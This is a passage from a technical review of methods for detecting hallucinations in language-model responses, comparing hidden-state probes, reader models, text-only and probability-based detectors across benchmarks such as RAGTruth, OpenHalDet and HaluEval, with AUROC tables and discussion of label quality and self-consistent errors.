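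| Hidden state | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response, middle layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Average over the response, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last token of the response | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

Averaging worked best here, although averages of token probabilities tend to hide a false claim. One likely reason is that a token's hidden state also contains information about the text before it, so an error can affect the hidden states of many later tokens. A single false date in a long report could still change the average too little to be detected. RAGTruth can't be used to test this because its longest test input, including the source, is only about 2,700 tokens.

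The probe also needs some limit on how closely it fits the training data. Without the reduction to 512 numbers, the probe on Qwen 2.5 14B ranked its training responses almost perfectly but scored 0.801 on the test set, compared with 0.894 when the reduction was used. Regularizing the full probe more strongly worked equally well.

On RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 with the 3B reader and 0.894 with the 14B one. LettuceDetect large, the best text-only detector in the comparison, scored 0.864. Prompting the same four readers to judge whether the response contained anything unsupported gave at most 0.728. Gorbett and Jana also found that a reader's verdict was much less informative than its perplexity.

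Combining the probe with LettuceDetect raised the AUROC to 0.924. The combined score is a weighted average of the two detectors' scores, with a weight of 0.45 for LettuceDetect and 0.55 for the probe. Rathmayr and colleagues chose these weights using the test set, but equal weights give nearly the same AUROC. The combination helps because the detectors do well on different tasks. The probe scored 0.838 on summaries, compared with 0.746 for LettuceDetect, while LettuceDetect was slightly ahead on business descriptions.

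The reader takes 60 to 198 milliseconds per response on an Nvidia A100, depending on its size, which is fast enough to check an answer before the user receives it. The probe works only with the reader and numerical precision used in training. When the researchers accidentally mixed two precisions, the AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16, so anyone who compresses the reader to save memory should probably retrain the probe.

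### Responses from GPT-4 and unseen generators

The average over all responses overstates how well the probe works for closed models. The table breaks down the AUROC by generator, with Qwen 2.5 14B as the reader.

| Generator | Responses with hallucinations | LettuceDetect large | Reader probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
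| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |

The probe did worse on the two closed models than on any of the open-weight ones. GPT-4's figures are uncertain because only 42 of its 450 responses contain a hallucination. The 95% confidence interval for the combined score runs from 0.807 to 0.930. The usual cutoff of 0.5 also fails when errors are rare. With it, the probe's F1 score was about 0.40 for responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, compared with 0.76 over all six generators.

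All six generators also contributed to the training data, so these results don't show how well the probes work on a new one. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore trained probes without one generator's responses and tested them on that generator. With equal amounts of training data, the average AUROC changed by less than 0.005. In a stricter version, they also removed the test prompts from the training data, because the other five generators had answered the same prompts. The AUROC then fell by 0.003 on average, and the change for individual generators ranged from −0.018 to +0.013. However, all six models date from 2023, so a current model that makes fewer and subtler errors differs more from the training generators than any model in this test.

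A change of task lowers the probes' scores more than a change of generator does. Without further training, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, but only 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. The low scores on dialogues may be due to RAGTruth having no dialogues. But RAGTruth does include summaries, and the same probes had scored 0.770 to 0.838 on them, so a missing task can't explain the low scores on HaluEval's summaries.

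Earlier work had probed models other than the generator, although Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of none. Singh and colleagues had published their detector five months before them, and Obeso and colleagues had tested probes on other models' text in 2025. SAPLMA, from 2023, began with statements that came from tables rather than from the probed model. Rathmayr and colleagues add a simple linear version, with results for each generator and tests on generators left out of training.

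### Facts the reader has not learned

Most of the evidence for probes on readers concerns faithfulness errors, which can be detected from the reader's input alone. If a passage gives 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures and the response gives 20 to 32, even a small model can represent the mismatch without any knowledge of pregnancy. This probably explains why a reader with half a billion parameters did almost as well as one with 9 billion on RAGTruth.

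When an answer has no sources, an open-weight reader may be unable to detect a factual error about something it never learned. Suppose a closed model gives the birth year of an obscure chemist, and the reader doesn't know the year. The reader might spread its probability evenly over 100 plausible years, so its surprisal would be 4.6 nats for the correct year and for each of the 99 false ones. Its hidden states may show that the chemist is unfamiliar, but not which year is right.

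Obeso and colleagues tested whether their LoRA probes for fabricated entities also work on answers from other models. They used five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained a probe for each on that model's own answers, and then applied it to answers from the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. A probe on one model can therefore detect factual errors in another model's answers, at least if the two models have learned roughly the same facts.

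In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, probes on larger readers did better on every generator's text, though those probes also had more trainable parameters. Every probe did worse on text from larger generators. They suggest that larger models write correct details that a smaller reader can't confirm, so the probe flags them as fabrications. This problem is likely to be worse with the newest closed models, which have learned far more obscure facts than the small readers in these studies, but Obeso and colleagues tested no closed generator.

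A user can reduce the problem by adding retrieved documents to the reader's input, provided the search finds the right passage.

The labels may also transfer between models. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's own answers or on those of Llama 3.1 8B, with AUROC differences of at most 0.02. Someone who replaces the reader with a better one could therefore reuse the labeled answers, but would need to train a new probe.

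### The missing experiment

None of these results measures how much accuracy a detector loses on faithfulness errors when it uses a reader instead of the generator. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a probe on the generator's own hidden states with the same responses, labels and method. Their comparison with ReDeEP doesn't isolate this loss, because ReDeEP is a different kind of score and used far fewer labels.

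Outsiders can't run this experiment on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but they could run it on the other four RAGTruth generators. They wouldn't need to generate new text, since a model given its original prompt and response should compute practically the same hidden states as when it generated the response. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B could each process both models' responses, which would separate the advantage of being the generator from the advantage of being a better model. Otherwise, activations from another model such as Qwen 2.5 14B might detect Llama 2 7B's hallucinations better than Llama's own activations do, just because Qwen is better at reading comprehension.

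The cross-model test from Obeso and colleagues used this design and found small differences, which suggests that a generator's own activations add little to the detection of fabricated entities. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used all the information in the model's output. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Neither study used RAGTruth's faithfulness errors, so how much the generator's own activations help detect those errors remains unmeasured.

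## Measured differences between access levels

OpenHalDet, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, is the broadest direct comparison of access levels. It tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from two Llama and two Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Eight of the datasets contain ordinary questions. The others cover news summaries, answers from retrieved documents, math, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading comprehension.

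All detectors score the same answers, excluding refusals, and are evaluated against the same labels from GPT-4o-mini. All sampling methods use the same five extra samples per question. Differences between detectors therefore can't come from differences in the text. Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

### Averages and best detectors

The table gives the AUROC over all 17 datasets. "Average" is the mean of all detectors at an access level, and "best" is the detector with the highest overall score.

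| Model | Text-only, average | Text-only, best | Probability, average | Probability, best | Weights, average | Weights, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.661 | 0.693 | 0.665 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.676 | 0.719 | 0.678 | 0.732 | 0.691 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.606 | 0.625 | 0.646 | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.618 | 0.627 | 0.652 | 0.706 | 0.658 | 0.757 |

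With Llama 3.2 3B, the average scores for the three access levels are within 0.006 of each other, and weight access has the lowest. But the best detector with weight access scores 0.062 higher than the best text-only detector. The best detectors with weight access also lead on the eight question datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes PRISM and SAPLMA scored 0.820 and 0.810 on these datasets, compared with 0.760 for perplexity and 0.737 for SelfCheckGPT.

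Both patterns can hold because the weight-access detectors' scores vary so much. With Llama 3.2 3B, MIND, SAPLMA and PRISM scored between 0.719 and 0.755, while the other five averaged 0.611. The lowest score, 0.567, came from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. The average for an access level depends mostly on which methods the researchers included, and users can choose a detector that scores above it.

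Comparing the best detector at each access level is also biased toward weight access, which had eight detectors while the other levels had four or five. But MIND alone scored between 0.742 and 0.757 on all four models, higher than the best text-only or probability detector on each, so weight access leads even without choosing a different detector for each model.

Li and colleagues' scoring method also makes weak detectors look better. If a detector's AUROC is below 0.5, they reverse its scores, so 0.40 becomes 0.60. None of the values in their main results is below 0.5. The effect is largest on small datasets. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B, and a detector that assigned random scores to them would average an AUROC of about 0.59 under this rule.

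### Tasks, model size and cost

The value of weight access also depended on the task. When Llama 3.1 8B had to choose and call software tools, SAPLMA scored 0.932, perplexity 0.832 and the best version of SelfCheckGPT 0.788. On news summaries by Llama 3.2 3B, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.700, and no weight-access detector scored above 0.624. On TriviaQA, with nearly 2,000 test answers from the same model, MIND scored only 0.015 higher than SelfCheckGPT, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

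Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets. The average AUROC was 0.667 for text-only detectors, 0.673 for probability detectors and 0.693 for weight-access detectors. The best detectors at these levels scored 0.707, 0.740 and 0.796, respectively. The best text-only detector was the model's stated confidence, which had averaged 0.61 on the same datasets with the 3B model. These results suggest that the best probes keep their lead in a larger model, though Li and colleagues do not explain how they chose the seven datasets.

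Li and colleagues measured how long each method took to score 100 answers from Llama 3.2 3B on one Nvidia H800, and sampling was by far the slowest.

| Detector | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 |
| PRISM | 4.8 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 |
| MIND | 84.3 |
| EigenScore | 433.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, two versions | 441.1 and 444.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 |

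SelfCheckGPT took almost 100 times as long as SAPLMA because the model had to generate five more answers to each question. EigenScore was just as slow, so access to the weights doesn't make a detector fast if it still needs samples. These times exclude labeling answers, which SAPLMA, PRISM and MIND need but SelfCheckGPT does not.

### Trained and untrained detectors

The leading weight-access detectors used hidden states, but Li and colleagues also trained them on labeled answers from each dataset. None of the text-only or probability detectors had this training. OpenHalDet therefore can't show how much of the lead comes from the weights and how much from the labels.

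The paper's summary table understates how much the tests relied on labels. It lists MIND as unsupervised and semantic entropy probes as trained on semantic entropy, which matches their original designs. But according to the appendix, Li and colleagues trained both on hallucination labels. They also used labels to choose HaloScope's settings and to decide which end of the CCS direction means "false".

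EigenScore is the only weight-access detector in the benchmark that did not learn from labels. It averaged 0.624 over the four main models. Comparing the wording of the same five samples, which requires only text, averaged 0.645 and did at least as well as EigenScore on every model. Hidden states therefore gave no advantage without labels in this one comparison.

Training on labels did not ensure accurate detection either. The ICR Probe, a classifier that tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, averaged only about 0.59 despite using labels, hidden states and attention maps.

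The cost analysis offers weak evidence that trained detectors do worse when labels are scarce. Its AUROCs differ from the main results, apparently because they come from the small timing runs, which used at most 100 answers per dataset, leaving about 60 for training and 20 for testing. On the four datasets involved, SAPLMA scored 0.725 in the main results but 0.583 in the timing runs, and MIND fell from 0.725 to 0.629. Perplexity, which needs no training, rose from 0.673 to 0.773. The exact values mean little with so few test answers, but a drop for the trained detectors is expected.

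A fair test would use the same labeled answers for every access level. Researchers would train one classifier on the text, one on the log-probabilities and one on the hidden states, then test all three on the same new answers, including some from a task left out of training. They would separately compare the detectors that need no labels.

Some studies include parts of this test. Shapiro and colleagues trained a text classifier on the same responses as HALT and found that the advantage of log-probabilities depended on which model they came from. LOS-Net, trained on probabilities, did about as well as a trained probe in three of four factual comparisons. Li, Ma and Wang added hidden states to a detector that already used all the model's output, and its AUROC rose by less than 0.04. When detectors with and without weight access both have labels, the advantage of weight access looks much smaller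 than in OpenHalDet.

Probing studies often check whether a probe could fit a task with shuffled labels just as well. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline for probes that predict correctness. They should beat what someone could learn without internal access, from the answer's text, the question's difficulty or a separate text encoder with fixed weights.

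A probe that mainly recognizes hard questions could score well on OpenHalDet, because answers to all of a dataset's questions are ranked together. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) accounted for question difficulty when studying models that pass text through the same layers several times. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty when the test compared answers to different questions, though they could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

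### The same detectors on CoQA, SQuAD and XSum

Shapiro and colleagues compared HALT with results that Bazarova and colleagues had published for seven other detectors. The table gives the AUROC for CoQA, SQuAD and XSum (a set of news summaries). TOHA uses the structure of a model's attention maps.

| Detector | Access | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | text-only | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
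| Semantic entropy | text-only | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HALT | probability | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| TOHA | weights | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| EigenScore | weights | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| HaloScope | weights | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | weights | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Check | weights | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

A text-only detector came first on CoQA and XSum, and HALT, a probability detector, came first on SQuAD. TOHA was the most consistent, coming second on all three. A researcher who tested only CoQA would conclude that text is enough. HALT's small lead over TOHA on SQuAD is weak evidence because the two scores come from separate experiments.

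The same detector can also score very differently on datasets with the same name. In OpenHalDet, EigenScore reached 0.734 on SQuAD with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.45 here. Reversing the ranking would raise 0.45 only to 0.55, so it can't explain the gap. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.764 on CoQA in OpenHalDet and 0.91 here, perhaps partly because it had 20 samples instead of five. Belikova and Rykov say that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the kinds of error, labels, metrics and test cases are similar enough. Tables that combine AUROCs from several papers rarely meet that condition.

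### Flawed labels and answer length

Changing only the labels can change which detector performs best. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that many studies use to decide whether an answer is correct. An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "Hartford" and the model answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only one of the answer's nine words matches the reference, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.2 and the correct answer is labeled a hallucination.

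Janiak and colleagues scored the same detectors with both kinds of label. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions.

| Detector | Labels from ROUGE-L | Labels from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

EigenScore, the only one of the three methods that needs the weights, ranked first with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy ranked first with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Janiak and colleagues report that switching to the GPT-4o-mini labels lowered perplexity's score by 45.9%, but they divide by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Switching labels did not always have this large an effect, and with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, both perplexity and semantic entropy scored higher with the GPT-4o-mini labels.

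To find out whether ROUGE-L or GPT-4o-mini gave better labels, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include cases where the two methods disagreed. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Both figures would probably be higher on ordinary answers, where the two methods disagree less often.

OpenHalDet also uses GPT-4o-mini to label answers, so some of its labels are probably wrong too. These errors may favor trained detectors over perplexity, which isn't trained on the labels. If GPT-4o-mini tends to reject a certain kind of correct answer, a probe trained on its labels can learn to do the same, which will raise the probe's test score because the test labels contain the same errors.

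Answer length is another shortcut, because wrong answers in these tests were usually longer. EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues therefore tried detectors that measure only length. With Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 over three question sets, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore. With Llama, the spread of the lengths reached 0.751, compared with 0.747 for EigenScore and 0.773 for semantic entropy. Anyone with text-only access can compute both length scores.

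Length does not explain every result. On the test set for HALT, Shapiro and colleagues found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, while HALT reached 0.72. A length baseline takes almost no work to report, but OpenHalDet doesn't include one.

### Confident errors about things the model knows

Average scores can also hide the errors that matter most when choosing a level of access. If a model gives a false answer with high probability and repeats it in every sample, the probabilities and the sampled text are both misleading, but the hidden states might still reveal the error.

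In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They kept the questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that the model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put each question into a longer prompt, such as one in which a child asks for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong. They measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. They counted an error as certain if the model's certainty was above the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

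Between 10% and 40% of the errors were certain by this standard. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, from 9% to 43%, across models and measures of certainty. Instruction tuning made the errors more certain. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

These percentages alone don't establish a separate kind of error, since some errors will pass any cutoff unless certainty separates right and wrong answers perfectly. Better evidence is that high-certainty errors recurred on the same questions under different prompts more often than chance would predict. For base Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions in either prompt's set of high-certainty errors were in both sets, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

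Simhi and colleagues also tested methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain. All of them let through a substantial share of the errors, and a stricter cutoff would have blocked more correct answers. Because these experiments used only probabilities and samples, they don't show whether hidden states would have done better.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues did test hidden states in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning. Unlike Simhi and colleagues, they didn't require the model to be able to answer the question correctly, so these errors include false beliefs as well as lapses.

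Self-consistent errors may become a larger share of the total as models improve. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the largest Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smallest, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

Tan and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately, with the same number of errors in each test. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA.

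| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.909 | 0.807 |

Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors almost as well as the probes did, but it did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. By definition, the samples for a self-consistent error all fall into one group, so these errors have lower entropy than correct answers whose samples vary, as some do.

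The probes also lost accuracy, but they still detected many of the errors that sampling missed. This is the clearest measured benefit of hidden states over the other signals. It would barely show in an average over all errors if most errors varied from sample to sample. Orgad and colleagues had found a weaker signal for repeated errors, but their probes had the harder task of distinguishing them from all other patterns of answers.

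This comparison has the same confound as OpenHalDet, because only the probes learned from labels. Testing them on the other question set removes part of that advantage, since they can't rely on the topics and wording of one dataset. They still reached 0.749. But Tan and colleagues did not train a text classifier on the same answers, so a knowledgeable text-only judge might do as well.

A probe's success also depends on how the error arises. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguished false answers that draw on the model's associations with a subject from those that don't. For example, a model might give the city where a chemist worked as her birthplace because it associates her with that city. Detectors based on hidden states did significantly worse on errors of this kind, probably because the model recalls stored information in much the same way when it answers correctly.

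Hidden states can reveal mistakes in a calculation that a model's stated confidence does not reveal. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe of a model's internal state could detect that the model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence reflected little more than whether the final answer looked plausible. The paper cautions that detecting this state is different from predicting what the model will do.

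To detect self-consistent errors, though, a probe can also use hidden states from a model other than the generator. Models rarely share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer and trained another probe on its hidden states. Combining the two probes raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.807 to 0.864.

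They also tested the second probe alone, on SciQ answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The generator's own probe scored 0.825.

| Reader model | Reader's probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Even a 3B reader scored within 0.013 of the generator's own hidden states, and the two large readers scored higher. For these errors, a reader with more knowledge helped detection more than access to the generator's weights did. This is encouraging for users of closed models, but the large readers had about ten times as many parameters as the generator, an advantage no open-weight reader is likely to have over GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.
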